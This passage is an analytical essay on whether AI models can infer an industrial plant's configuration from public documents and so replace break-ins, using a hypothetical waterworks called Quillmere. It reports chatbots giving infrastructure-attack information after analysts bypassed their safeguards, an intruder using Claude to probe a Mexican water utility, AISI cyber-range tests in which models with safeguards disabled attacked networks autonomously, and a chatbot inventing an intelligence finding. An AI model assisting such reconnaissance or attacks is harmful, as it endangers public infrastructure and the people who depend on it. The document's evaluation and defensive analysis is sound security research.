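| Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model | – | 46.1% | 49.8% |
| The same small model after special training | 97.8% | 91.6% | 53.2% |

GPT-5.6 scored highest on the real network-style diagrams, at 68.7 percent. If its misses and false connections were about equally common, then in a diagram with 20 connections it would have got about 14 right, missed six and invented six. That might be enough for an engineer who wanted a rough idea of the network, but for an attacker at Quillmere, one of the six missed connections could be the only link between the office and the pumps.

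The small model's results show that tests on generated diagrams can be misleading. Special training doubled its score on diagrams of the kind it had trained on, but added less than four points on real network-style ones. The generated diagrams were also fairly simple, averaging 13 items and 23 connections, while a plant diagram can have several times as many.

These figures may already understate what the newest models can do. Guo and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, which appears to be much better at reading dense notation. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 on a test of transcribing printed music for string quartets, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19. Reading a network diagram is a different task, but it also requires keeping track of many small marks and how they relate.

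Improving models' ability to read images would help most with leaked files, in which many of the diagrams are scans. It would help less when only public documents are available, since owners seldom publish such diagrams.

### Working out a plant from its labels

The experiment closest to inferring a configuration had a peaceful purpose, which was to convert engineering diagrams into a form that software can use. Many plants still keep their piping and instrumentation diagrams on paper or as scanned images. Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, compared two ways of converting them with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

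In the first, the model looked at the diagram and listed the equipment and all the connections in a single step. In the second, it listed only the labels of the equipment and instruments in the diagram. The researchers then gave this list to another copy of the model, which never saw the diagram, along with a short description of the process and a document with general design rules. The rules explained how engineers usually name and connect equipment, and how sensors, controllers and valves usually relate to one another. From this material, the second copy had to work out what was connected to what.

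The researchers tested the methods on two diagrams, one of a plant that separates nitrogen from air (38 items and 53 connections) and one of a plant that removes sulphur from flue gas (73 items and 101 connections). They listed the true connections by hand, ran each method ten times, and counted every missing, extra or wrong item and connection. The method with the blind second copy was more accurate than reading the whole diagram in one step.

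The second copy was given type-level rules and a list of parts, but no connections. When its inferences were scored against the truth, it did better than a model that could see the lines in the diagram. Green and colleagues had found this kind of diagram very useful to an attacker.

However, the comparison partly reflects how badly models read lines, and a method can outperform a model that reads them poorly without being accurate enough to act on. The list of labels was also very informative because it was complete and came from the diagram itself, and engineers choose labels that indicate what a part does and where it belongs. Both diagrams followed the same American standard and named parts consistently, which the researchers wanted so that naming would not affect the comparison. An outsider at Quillmere would not have such a list, since a tender might mention three pumps and a flow meter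 but not the other forty parts.

The method also depends on the plant being ordinary. General design rules describe what engineers normally do, so they help most where a guess would also have been right. Someone inferring the layout of Natanz from the usual design of an enrichment plant would have missed the extra valves and protection system that Stuxnet's pressure attack depended on.

Even a perfect reconstruction of this kind would show only how the equipment is arranged. At Quillmere, it could supply much of facts 5, 6 and 8. Network addresses, set points and the plant's current state cannot be inferred from the piping layout.

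### What chatbots reveal about infrastructure

Researchers at NCITE, an American centre for counterterrorism research, studied how people of varying skill could use public maps, satellite pictures and generative AI to examine infrastructure facilities. The University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Plotting an Attack on Infrastructure Used to Require a Team* (2026) reports that even users with little skill could identify basic characteristics of a facility from free satellite pictures, and that with AI they reached more sophisticated conclusions than one would expect from people without training.

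Analysts at the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, tested three popular chatbots between August and December 2025 after bypassing their safeguards. All three gave detailed information on every topic, including attacks on infrastructure. In *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026), the analysts add that people could probably have found the same information through ordinary research.

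Both findings concern how easily people can get information, and both organisations were mainly thinking of physical attacks. A satellite picture shows roughly what Quillmere's own website explains to schoolchildren. A more sophisticated conclusion is not necessarily correct, and neither organisation's account includes a score for how often the AI was right about a facility.

AI companies have occasionally described what state-linked users ask their models. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that an Iranian group known as CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT to research industrial controllers and had asked about default passwords. OpenAI thought the group had gained little it could not have found with ordinary tools. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed groups, especially Iranian ones, had used its Gemini models for tasks including research on defence organisations. Google also thought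 the models had sped up the groups' work without giving them new abilities.

Those reports describe models far weaker than today's and cover only what the companies noticed on their own services. Still, the questions about default passwords fit what happened in Poland a year later, where attackers did most of the damage using type-level knowledge of that kind. The Iranian group was apparently asking what is true of every unit of a product, rather than asking the model to work out how one particular site was set up.

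### Comparing an inferred configuration with the real one

A direct test of the second premise would give a model only the documents that an outsider can get about a real installation, ask it for the configuration, and compare its answer with the owner's records. No results from such a test appear to be public. Zhu and colleagues scored inferred connections against the truth, but they started with a complete list of parts from an internal diagram. Klauzer and colleagues compared a model of Austria's grid with reference data, but people and conventional software built that model, and it did not cover the inside of substations.

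The gap is less surprising given how thin the related research is. Palmieri and colleagues found no standard, open benchmark for AI systems that do open-source intelligence work. More than twenty of the studies they reviewed mention invented facts as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete system produced them. It reported a rate of 4 percent, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. Researchers have studied inference about people far more than inference about machines, yet work on inferring personal attributes indirectly made up only 5.8 percent of the research on privacy and language models that *Position* (2025) surveyed.

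A useful test would have to separate the four operations. The simplest way is to ask the model the same questions twice, once with the documents and once with only the information that the site is a waterworks of a certain size. Correct answers in the second run are guesswork, so only the difference between the two scores measures what the documents contributed. The test should also ask about facts that no document reveals, to check whether the model responds that they can't be determined.

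A suitable test site would be hard to find. Nobody advertised tenders or jobs for a laboratory plant like the one Green and colleagues built, so the model would have no public notices to work from, even though the plant's configuration is known. Working plants do publish such notices, but their owners have good reason to keep the result of a test secret, especially if the model did well. A closed plant might work if its owner still had accurate records and the old notices were still online. Owners and intelligence agencies can run such tests privately on systems they control, and some may have done so already.

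## Whether an inferred configuration can be trusted unchecked

The third premise of the replacement claim is that an inferred configuration is accurate enough to use unchecked. A model that had read everything public about Quillmere might fill in all twelve facts, and most of its answers may be right. But a plan that depends on all twelve fails if one is wrong, and the finished list doesn't show which one is wrong.

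### The chance that all twelve facts are right

The probabilities in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose each of the four product facts has a 0.95 chance of being right, each of the four arrangement facts 0.7, and each of the last four (addresses, settings and current state) 0.1. Suppose also that an error in one fact makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chances then multiply:

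- four product facts: 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81
- first eight facts: 0.95⁴ × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.20
- all twelve facts: 0.95⁴ × 0.7⁴ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.00002

All twelve facts on the list would be right about once in 50,000 tries. On average, seven would be right, and someone who checked a few product names would probably be impressed.

How much the errors matter depends on the attacker's aim. Recognition needs only facts 1 and 3, and the chance that both are right is 0.90. A crude effect needs facts 1, 7 and 9, and the chance that all three are right is 0.067, or one in 15.

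If Quillmere's engineers left many settings at their factory defaults, and this raises the chance of getting each of the last four facts right to 0.6, the chance that all twelve are right rises to about 0.025, or one in 40. That is almost 1,300 times the original chance. A model that never got a product name wrong would improve the original chance by less than a quarter. Models are probably best at product names already, so progress there is the easiest to expect, but it would help this attacker least.

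A probability of 0.6 is too high for fact 12, because no factory setting determines which pump is out for repair today. If that fact's probability stays at 0.1, the chance that all twelve facts are right is one in 240. Facts 10 and 11 are long lists. If a list has 50 lines and each line has a 95 percent chance of being right, the whole list is right only 8 percent of the time, although an attacker might not need every line.

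### When one document is wrong

Errors are rarely independent, because several facts often come from the same document. Suppose instead that each group of four facts comes from one document, so the four are either all right or all wrong.

| Assumption | First eight facts right | All twelve facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, last four facts at 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.00002 |
| Independent errors, last four facts at 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
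| One document per group, last four facts at 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| One document per group, last four facts at 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Shared sources therefore make an entirely correct list much more likely, so the tiny probability calculated by assuming independent errors overstates the attacker's difficulty. Still, the whole list can't be more likely to be right than its least certain fact.

Shared sources also make large failures more likely. All four product facts would be wrong together about six times in a million if their errors were independent, but one time in 20 if the facts all came from one document.

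Errors can also spread beyond the group. Suppose Quillmere's owner advertised for one make of controller and the winning bidder supplied another. A model that relies on the tender gets the make wrong and then uses the wrong manual, which gives it the wrong software version, factory addresses, address format and range for the alarm limits. Relying on this one document has made facts 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11 wrong. The five wrong answers are also consistent with each other, which would normally be a reason to trust them.

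Agreement between documents can also mislead. If three documents are each wrong one time in ten, independently of one another, all three are wrong only once in a thousand cases. But if a supplier's brochure and an engineer's online profile both repeat what the tender said, the three are one source, and the chance that all three are wrong is still one in ten. Documents seldom list their sources. Checking with a second model may not help much either, since it would be given the same tender and may have learned the same habits from similar training text.

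### Choices that left no trace

However good a model is, it cannot infer some facts from open documents. If an engineer could have chosen either of two alarm levels, and the choice affected no document an outsider can get, the model cannot work out from those documents which level the engineer chose.

Probability theory makes this exact. Let *A* and *B* be the two possible levels and *D* everything in the documents. Then

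P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)].

The left side is the odds of *A* against *B* after reading the documents. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second compares how likely the documents would be under each level. If the choice had no influence on the documents, the second fraction is 1, and reading them does not change the odds.

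Suppose the height of Quillmere's overflow leaves 40 equally plausible levels for the high-water alarm. A reader with no other clue has a one in 40 chance of guessing the right one. Ten such alarms, set independently, have 40¹⁰ possible combinations, or about 10¹⁶.

A hard mathematical problem is different, because its statement already determines the answer and a better reasoner may find it.

The limit is logically certain, but it is hard to say in advance which facts it covers. A better model may notice a trace that everyone else has missed, so an owner who believes that a setting has left no trace could be wrong. Similarly, models could still infer things about Reddit users after a commercial tool had removed the obvious clues.

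Much of what staff know about a plant is probably largely undocumented. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Jason Christopher, who wrote up the survey, told Infosecurity Magazine (*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, 2026) that after an alarm, it matters who holds "the knowledge that is not written down".

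### Standards, templates and factory settings

Engineers seldom choose at random. They follow standards, reuse the template from their last project, and leave factory settings alone if the equipment works. If Quillmere's contractor numbers controllers the same way at every site, one leaked project file could reveal the pattern for dozens of waterworks. A choice that looks arbitrary from Quillmere's documents alone may then be easy to predict.

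There is good evidence that many owners keep the usual settings. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory counted about 19.6 million distinct OT devices and services reachable from the internet in 2024. Many used the standard port numbers, which identify the service a message is for. The count doesn't give the share of all owners who keep such settings, partly because a scan recognises a device more easily when it uses the standard number.

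A separate SANS survey, on AI threats, supports the same conclusion. Michael Hoffman, who wrote it, says that because of AI-enabled scanning, owners can no longer assume nobody will come across an obscure device, and that they never properly secured many of these devices (Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026)).

The reply is strongest for settings that work without being changed, such as a default password or port number, and weakest where the product can't run until somebody enters a value for the site. A new controller has no factory setting for the level at which Quillmere's reservoir is too full, and no standard lists which pump broke this morning. Names and numbering fall in between, since they often follow a template that an outsider may or may not have seen.

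Even where the reply is right, the attacker is betting that Quillmere is a typical site. In Poland the attackers could take such risks because they had access to the devices and could check their guesses by trying the default logins. An attacker who wants a hidden, controlled effect may not get a second try.

### What owners know about their own systems

Often the owner could not confirm that the list was correct either. Only 21 percent of the organisations in Honeywell's survey reported a complete inventory, and other surveys from 2026 had similar results.

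Fortinet's *2026 State of Operational Technology and Cybersecurity Report* (2026) surveyed more than 700 operational technology (OT) professionals, according to SecurityBrief UK. Fourteen percent said they could see all their OT systems, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and about 23 percent could see only half (Computertrends' *Kdy je více zaznamenaných útoků dobrou zprávou?*). Palo Alto Networks surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders at large infrastructure operators and found that most could not see every device on their OT networks. Old equipment was the most common reason, named by 52 percent (Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026)).

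Both companies sell products that help owners see their networks, and visibility is a looser idea than a complete inventory. Self-assessments can also change quickly. In Fortinet's survey, the share of respondents who gave their security programme the highest rating fell from 49 to 17 percent in a year, which Computertrends interprets as a more honest view rather than a real decline. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but three surveys by different companies all indicate that most owners lack a full view of their networks.

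This limits outsiders because most of the documents they read come from the owner or its contractors. If Quillmere's owner has forgotten a temporary connection between two networks, tenders and diagrams are unlikely to show it. An intruder who scans the network might still find it.

The first SANS survey also shows how confident people can be about a plant without having tested it. Every industrial security chief who answered said their plants would keep running even if the office computers were completely compromised. Of the 696 practitioners surveyed, only 15 percent said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 percent did not know. The two groups answered somewhat different questions, and the group of chiefs was smaller. Christopher commented that "an untested assumption is not a capability", which applies to an attacker's plan as well as an owner's.

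### Inside the network and still wrong

An attack may not work as planned even when the attackers are already inside the target's network. On 17 December 2016 attackers opened every circuit breaker at a transmission station north of Kyiv and blacked out part of the city. The grid operator's staff restored power about an hour later. In *Anatomy of an attack*, Slowik (2018) reconstructed the events from logs and recovered files, and linked the group responsible to Russian interests. The attackers had been in the operator's office network since October at the latest and in its control network since 1 December. By the middle of December they knew the names of more than 100 machines.

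The blackout lasted an hour, which seemed a small effect for such elaborate software. Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, reassessed the attack in 2019 and concluded that the blackout was only meant to be the beginning. Greenberg (2019) explains the theory in *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*. After the blackout, the attackers disabled the station's computers and tried to disable four protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. If the staff had restored power by hand without the relays, an overload might have damaged the equipment and prolonged the outage for weeks or months.

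The attack on the relays failed because the software sent its messages to the wrong network addresses. Greenberg calls this a probable mistake in network configuration, but Slowik's earlier analysis of the code found that a programming error had reversed the order of the numbers in each address. The attackers may therefore have had the right addresses.

Other problems had more to do with the site. The attackers tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but compromised fewer than they intended, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. The staff may have restored power sooner than the attackers expected. The station may also have had backup relays, which could have prevented the damage even if the software had worked. Dragos' analysts could not tell, because they lacked complete information about the safety systems.

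The case is therefore weaker evidence of false beliefs about a configuration than it first appears. A perfect list of facts about the station would not have corrected the programming error. A realistic test could have revealed it, but testing on the live relays might have exposed the attackers. They had more than two weeks inside the control network to check which machines were there and which passwords worked, and they still missed the mistake. Someone with only documents could not have made those checks.

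In 2022 attackers prepared a successor aimed at high-voltage substations. MITRE's *Industroyer2* (2023) records that they built the software on 23 March and set it to run on 8 April. Defenders found it before that date, so nobody learned whether its makers had the substations' configuration right this time.

### A ship with the wrong cargo

A case from the spring of 2026 shows how an unchecked inference can look like an established fact. During the war with Iran, US intelligence indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for nuclear weapons, and the military prepared to board it. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence report and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous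 sources.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined classified data with open-source material and invented a conclusion. The analyst did not notice, used AI again to put the finding into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command.

The formatting probably mattered as much as the original mistake, because readers of the finished document could not easily tell which statements came from intelligence and which from the chatbot. An inferred configuration can have the same fault if a model puts a documented product name and a guessed alarm limit in the same table.

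Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, a Serbian summary of the CNN story, notes that it is unclear which chatbot the analyst used and what it misidentified. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often a leading model would make such a mistake, although one source told CNN that it was not the only such case. Officials also described pressure to produce intelligence faster, and said that younger analysts may be more willing to trust the tools.

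The officials discovered the error without boarding the ship, so an attacker can check some inferences without looking inside the target. Anyone with the sources can check whether they support a conclusion, and an attacker could have a second model do this for every fact about Quillmere. That would catch many invented facts, but not errors that come from a genuine drawing of pipes the owner has since moved.

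### How far to trust the model's own confidence

An attacker might also ask the model for its confidence in each answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. At Quillmere, such a model might give 95 percent confidence for the make of the controllers and 10 percent for an alarm limit.

Good calibration would help an attacker who doesn't mind which waterworks to hit. With inferred configurations for a hundred sites, the attacker could discard those where the model is unsure and keep the few where it is confident about everything that matters. Without good calibration, two or three of the hundred configurations might be entirely right, but the attacker would not know which.

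A model's confidence can be well calibrated overall but misleading on the facts that matter. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, each with 70 percent confidence, and gets 95 of 100 right about products but only 45 of 100 right about settings. In total 140 of the 200 are right, which is exactly 70 percent, but that figure is far too low for products and far too high for settings.

To discover this, someone has to compare the answers with the truth, class by class. Lermen and colleagues could tune their system for identifying forum users to 99 percent accuracy because they knew the right matches. To do the same, an attacker would need real configurations, and would probably have to break in somewhere to get them. An attacker who already had insider access to a few similar plants could make the comparison more easily.

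Even perfect calibration would not supply a missing fact. If the model correctly assigns its best guess at the high-water alarm a one in 40 chance of being right, the attacker learns not to rely on that guess but has no better one.

### Documents planted to mislead

Errors can also be deliberate. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 2026) points out that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data an attractive military strategy. The owner of a control system could similarly leave a false network diagram where thieves are likely to find it.

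Such a decoy may work even on people who never see it. If an attacker thinks one in five stolen diagrams is fake and can't tell which, they can give any fact that rests on a diagram alone at most a 0.8 chance of being right. Owners who plant no decoys also benefit, as long as attackers believe that some owners do. A decoy can also contain a password that no employee uses, so that any attempt to log in with it raises an alarm.

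An owner can plant only so much false information in practice, especially in public documents. Quillmere's owner can hardly name the wrong controllers in a tender, because bidders would then offer the wrong parts. A false diagram on the company's own server could mislead a repair crew in an emergency. An owner without a complete inventory would also struggle to keep the false records separate from the true ones.

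A model that compares hundreds of documents may detect one that contradicts the rest. But the system's owner could also use a model to produce a set of false documents that agree with one another. It is not obvious whether models help the owner more or the people trying to infer the configuration.

### A test with a sealed answer

Researchers can measure the accuracy of inferred configurations without putting a working plant at risk. They would need the consent of a plant's owner, preferably one whose plant has recently closed.

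Engineers would first record the true configuration by inspecting the plant, since the owner's records may be wrong. Two engineers should do this separately, to show how often inspectors disagree. An independent party would then seal the answers, the questions and the scoring rules. For a closed plant, the answers should describe a fixed date near the end of its operation, and the state of the equipment on that date would have to come from saved logs.

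| Class of fact | Example question | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Which model is this controller? | The exact model |
| Arrangement | Which pumps does it run? | Every pump it runs and no others |
| Addresses and settings | At what level does the high-water alarm sound? | A value within a margin fixed beforehand |
| State at a given moment | Which pumps were running at noon on the chosen date? | The exact set of pumps |

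A separate team would collect the public documents and give them to a model with no internet connection, so that it could not contact the plant or its owner. The model would answer factual questions with a probability for each answer, and could mark a question as unanswerable from the documents. Nobody would ask it for an attack plan. The owner would get the detailed results, and the researchers would publish only the scores for each class.

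A second run without documents would measure guesswork and test the argument about standards and factory settings. If the model still scored near 60 percent on addresses and settings, that argument would be largely correct. If it scored close to zero both with and without documents, those choices would have left little trace that it could use. In a further run, the researchers could replace one genuine document with a false one and count how many answers changed, to measure both the effect of a decoy and how errors spread.

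The model's stated probabilities need to be scored separately from its answers. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given at 0.9 scores 0.81, and the same answer given at 0.1 scores 0.01. Lower scores are better, so the measure favors a model that gives low probabilities to answers that turn out to be wrong.

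One plant would not be enough, because answers about the same site tend to be right or wrong together. If the model produced no perfect lists for 20 plants, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out the one-in-40 rate from the invented example would take about 120 plants without a success. Measuring accuracy for each class of fact would take far fewer plants, since each one supplies dozens of questions and a model may get some of them right at every site.

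## Whether inference replaces breaking in

The fourth premise of the replacement claim is that an attacker needs nothing else that intrusion supplies. An outsider who had all twelve facts about Quillmere right would have a very good description of the waterworks but still no way to operate its pumps.

An attacker has to get into the system at some point, so the claim that inference replaces breaking in must mean that the attacker can study the system from outside and enter only to carry out the attack. The intrusion would then last perhaps an hour instead of months, giving the owner much less time to notice it.

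### What an intruder gets besides facts

An attacker who studies a system from inside also gets confirmation, the current state, access and a chance to test.

| What intrusion supplies | Example at Quillmere | Whether documents could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Seeing that the controllers are the model named in the tender | In part, if independent documents agree |
| Current state | Which pumps are running this morning | No |
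| Access | A login that works on the control network | No, although a leaked password may still work |
| A chance to test | Finding out whether a harmless command has the expected result | No, unless the attacker can build a copy |

An attacker can learn some configuration details without inference or a break-in. An employee could confirm the model of the controllers and say which pumps are running, but recruiting one also risks discovery. Langner concluded that Stuxnet's makers had tested their code on a copy of a centrifuge cascade, but a copy helps only if the attacker already knows what to build.

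A crude effect mostly requires access. The attackers in Poland tried default logins, and each one that worked gave them confirmation and access at once. A hidden, controlled effect requires everything in the table, and the information about the system's current state must stay accurate until the last minute.

### Nineteen months before a blackout

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The companies restored power within six hours by sending engineers to operate the substations by hand.

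The laboratory thinks deceptive emails probably gave the attackers their first access as early as May 2014, 575 days before the outage. That date is uncertain. The May 2014 emails were part of a campaign against Ukraine's railway administration that also reached one of the three companies, and a distributor in western Ukraine received another deceptive email in March 2015, nine months before the outage. An essay by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, says in one place that the attackers were inside for "more than six months" and in another that they were inside for a year and a half. Even six months is a long time to stay in a network unnoticed, but nobody has established how much of that time the attackers spent studying it.

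At two of the companies, operators watched as the attackers moved the cursors on their screens and opened the breakers. At the third, the attackers sent commands directly to the system that manages the distribution grid. An operator's screen links each breaker to its name and position, so an intruder who controls the screen doesn't need a list of addresses inside the controllers. This was a controlled effect because the attackers chose the physical result, but they didn't need to hide it once the lights were out. With this access, they needed much less of the process comprehension that Green and colleagues needed to overflow a tank in secret.

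Other parts of the attack depended on local arrangements. The attackers had scheduled the backup power supplies for telephones and data centres to switch off. They also disabled the devices that connected the control rooms to the breakers, and more than two months later the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely. A stolen diagram might have shown which devices the control rooms relied on, but the attackers also needed access to those devices.

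The long stay gave staff more chances to detect the attackers. The laboratory's analysts listed 48 signs that staff might have observed before the outage, and rated 34 of them as relatively easy to notice. Avoiding such signs is the main attraction of working from documents. But ten of the 48, including eight of the 34 easier ones, came from the deceptive emails and employees opening the attachments. Someone who already knew the configuration would still have had to get in, and would probably have left similar signs.

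### A state that still stole the diagrams

US agencies describe Volt Typhoon as a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state. In February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners published a joint advisory on the group, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept access to some of them for at least five years.

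According to the advisory, the group researched its targets extensively before each break-in, partly on the victims' own websites. Once inside, it still took diagrams and documents about OT equipment such as protective relays and switchgear. The Russian group that had downloaded a photograph of control equipment likewise searched energy companies' file servers for wiring diagrams.

Both groups had time, money and analysts, and both still broke in and took diagrams. The simplest explanation is that they could not find the diagrams in open documents. But Volt Typhoon may have copied them because it was already inside. The agencies judged that it wanted to be in position to disrupt infrastructure during a crisis, which required access whatever it already knew, and copying a folder of diagrams takes an intruder little effort. Many of these intrusions began before language models were much use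 for this kind of inference. They are therefore good evidence that skilled people did not replace intrusion with open documents, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with a model in late 2026.

### Three positions on what AI changes

People who agree that AI helps attackers can disagree about which part of the work it changes. The replacement claim is that documents take the place of reconnaissance. A more modest claim is that documents shorten reconnaissance because the intruder already knows what to look for. A third view is that advance knowledge matters less because AI can learn a system quickly after entry.

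BlueDot's essay comes fairly close to claiming that inference replaces breaking in. It describes reconnaissance and building the attack as the two most expensive stages, because attackers need deep knowledge of their target, and argues that AI could automate both. However, its examples are searching open-source code for flaws, writing personalised deceptive emails and corrupting the data that models learn from. These may help an attacker get in, but none of them reveals which valve a controller at Quillmere operates, so the essay's case for automated reconnaissance doesn't cover how a particular site is configured.

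The evidence better supports the more modest position that inference helps intruders but doesn't replace breaking in. Volt Typhoon researched its victims before entering, presumably because it found the research useful. At Quillmere, an outsider who had learned the product names from a tender could read the manuals beforehand and use the time inside to find addresses, limits and the state of the pumps. A good internal document might have shown the intruders at the Polish heating plant where to find the login page for the motor drives.

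If the third view is right, better inference from documents would matter less than it seems, because an attacker could get the same facts more accurately from inside the system. The best evidence for this view comes from a real intrusion and a series of tests on simulated networks.

### The Monterrey water utility

The attacker who used AI to sort stolen Mexican government data also broke into the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files from this intrusion, most of them programs written by AI, and published its findings in May 2026.

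The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that passed data between the industrial equipment and the office systems. Nobody had told Claude anything about industrial control, and the attacker had shown no earlier interest in it, but within hours of the break-in Claude identified the server as a route towards the utility's operations and rated it an important target. It then looked up the manufacturer's documentation.

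The attempt to get through the server failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control network.

Documents played a part only after the intruder had broken in. The intruder found the utility's product on the network and so didn't have to identify it from tenders. Public manuals then supplied general knowledge about that type of product. Dragos concluded that AI let the attacker adapt quickly to an environment without knowing its configuration in advance, and cut the time needed to write tools from days or weeks to hours. Claude repeatedly revised its programs based on what had worked.

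In the terms used for Quillmere, though, the model achieved recognition and learned something about how the networks were connected. No one has reported that it learned anything about pumps, limits or controller addresses. Dragos wrote that the AI models of the time added no new abilities specific to industrial systems. Dragos sells tools for monitoring OT networks and used the case to argue that owners need them, but its account of the failed attempt does not make the attacker look skilled.

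### The Cooling Tower tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built simulated networks, or cyber ranges, for a model to attack. One of them, called Cooling Tower, contains an industrial control system. The model starts with a goal and access to the network, and no one defends the range.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the Cooling Tower cyber range. It got stuck in the parts with ordinary computers, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with control equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete the range either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

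In April, every model failed on this range. In May, an updated version of Mythos Preview, a model AISI had already tested, succeeded in three of ten attempts (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a safety report that included AISI's findings on the model. Opus 5 reached three of the five goals in Cooling Tower on its best attempts. Mythos Preview was still the only model that had finished the test, which even the later Mythos 5 had not done. AISI drew no strong conclusion about what Opus 5 could do against operational technology.

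No later Cooling Tower result appears to be public, including any for the strongest current models, which have since done very well on a range with no industrial equipment.

### A hardened company network

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. It is much better protected than the earlier ranges, and its builders planted no route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models got through it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In July, no model had got through even a simpler network with basic defences.

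The models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These results strongly support the third view, at least for office networks, because the models did their reconnaissance after the run began and needed no documents about the site.

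The result is limited because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no people or AI systems responded to alerts. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to work their way towards, so the test shows much more about how well they learn a network from inside than about whether they can get in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to test starts outside and inside the network separately.

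The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges with real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which suggests that stronger protection still helps there. Separately from this test, OpenAI considers disruption of industrial systems one of the catastrophic misuses it tries to prevent.

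Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He also expected openly available models to reach a similar level during 2027.

A plant is harder to learn than an office network because office networks use the same few products nearly everywhere, and their machines respond to queries with names and versions. A plant's controller can return the number stored at an address, but the number may have no label identifying it as the level in Quillmere's reservoir. A strong model might estimate such meanings better than Ceccato and colleagues' tool, but its answers would still be estimates.

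Failed experiments also have worse consequences in a plant. A wrong guess in AISI's ranges does no harm, while a wrong command at Quillmere might stop a pump and send the operators looking for the cause. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found in June that AI attackers varied a great deal from run to run and left warning signs when a network had defences. The finding about reliability is probably out of date now that GPT-6 Astra exists. It is harder to tell from Zero Energy whether the model also leaves fewer warning signs, because nobody was monitoring for attacks there.

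Learning about the system after entry therefore looks most useful for a crude effect, where the attacker can accept some noise. Careful preparation still helps with a hidden effect, but much of it requires internal records that outsiders lack.

### Systems with no connection

The third view assumes that the attacker can watch what happens and try again, which may be impossible with an isolated system. Software carried across an air gap on a portable drive may never be able to send anything back. If it can't, its makers won't learn that a pump has a different name from the one they expected. They also can't send a corrected version unless someone makes another trip.

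Feedback makes a configuration much easier to guess. In the earlier example of ten alarms with 40 possible levels each, an attacker with one attempt and no feedback has about one chance in 10¹⁶ of guessing every level correctly. An attacker who can check guesses for each alarm separately needs only about 205 guesses on average.

Real attackers have more information than that, and they can write software that adapts to what it finds, as Stuxnet did. But Stuxnet's makers had to know in advance what the code should check for.

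Knowledge from documents would therefore be most useful for isolated systems, but outsiders are likely to find the fewest documents about them. Air gaps are inconvenient, so owners usually reserve them for systems they consider sensitive, such as military networks and nuclear plants. That sensitivity also gives owners a reason to publish little, which would leave a model the fewest ordinary tenders and brochures from which to infer a configuration.

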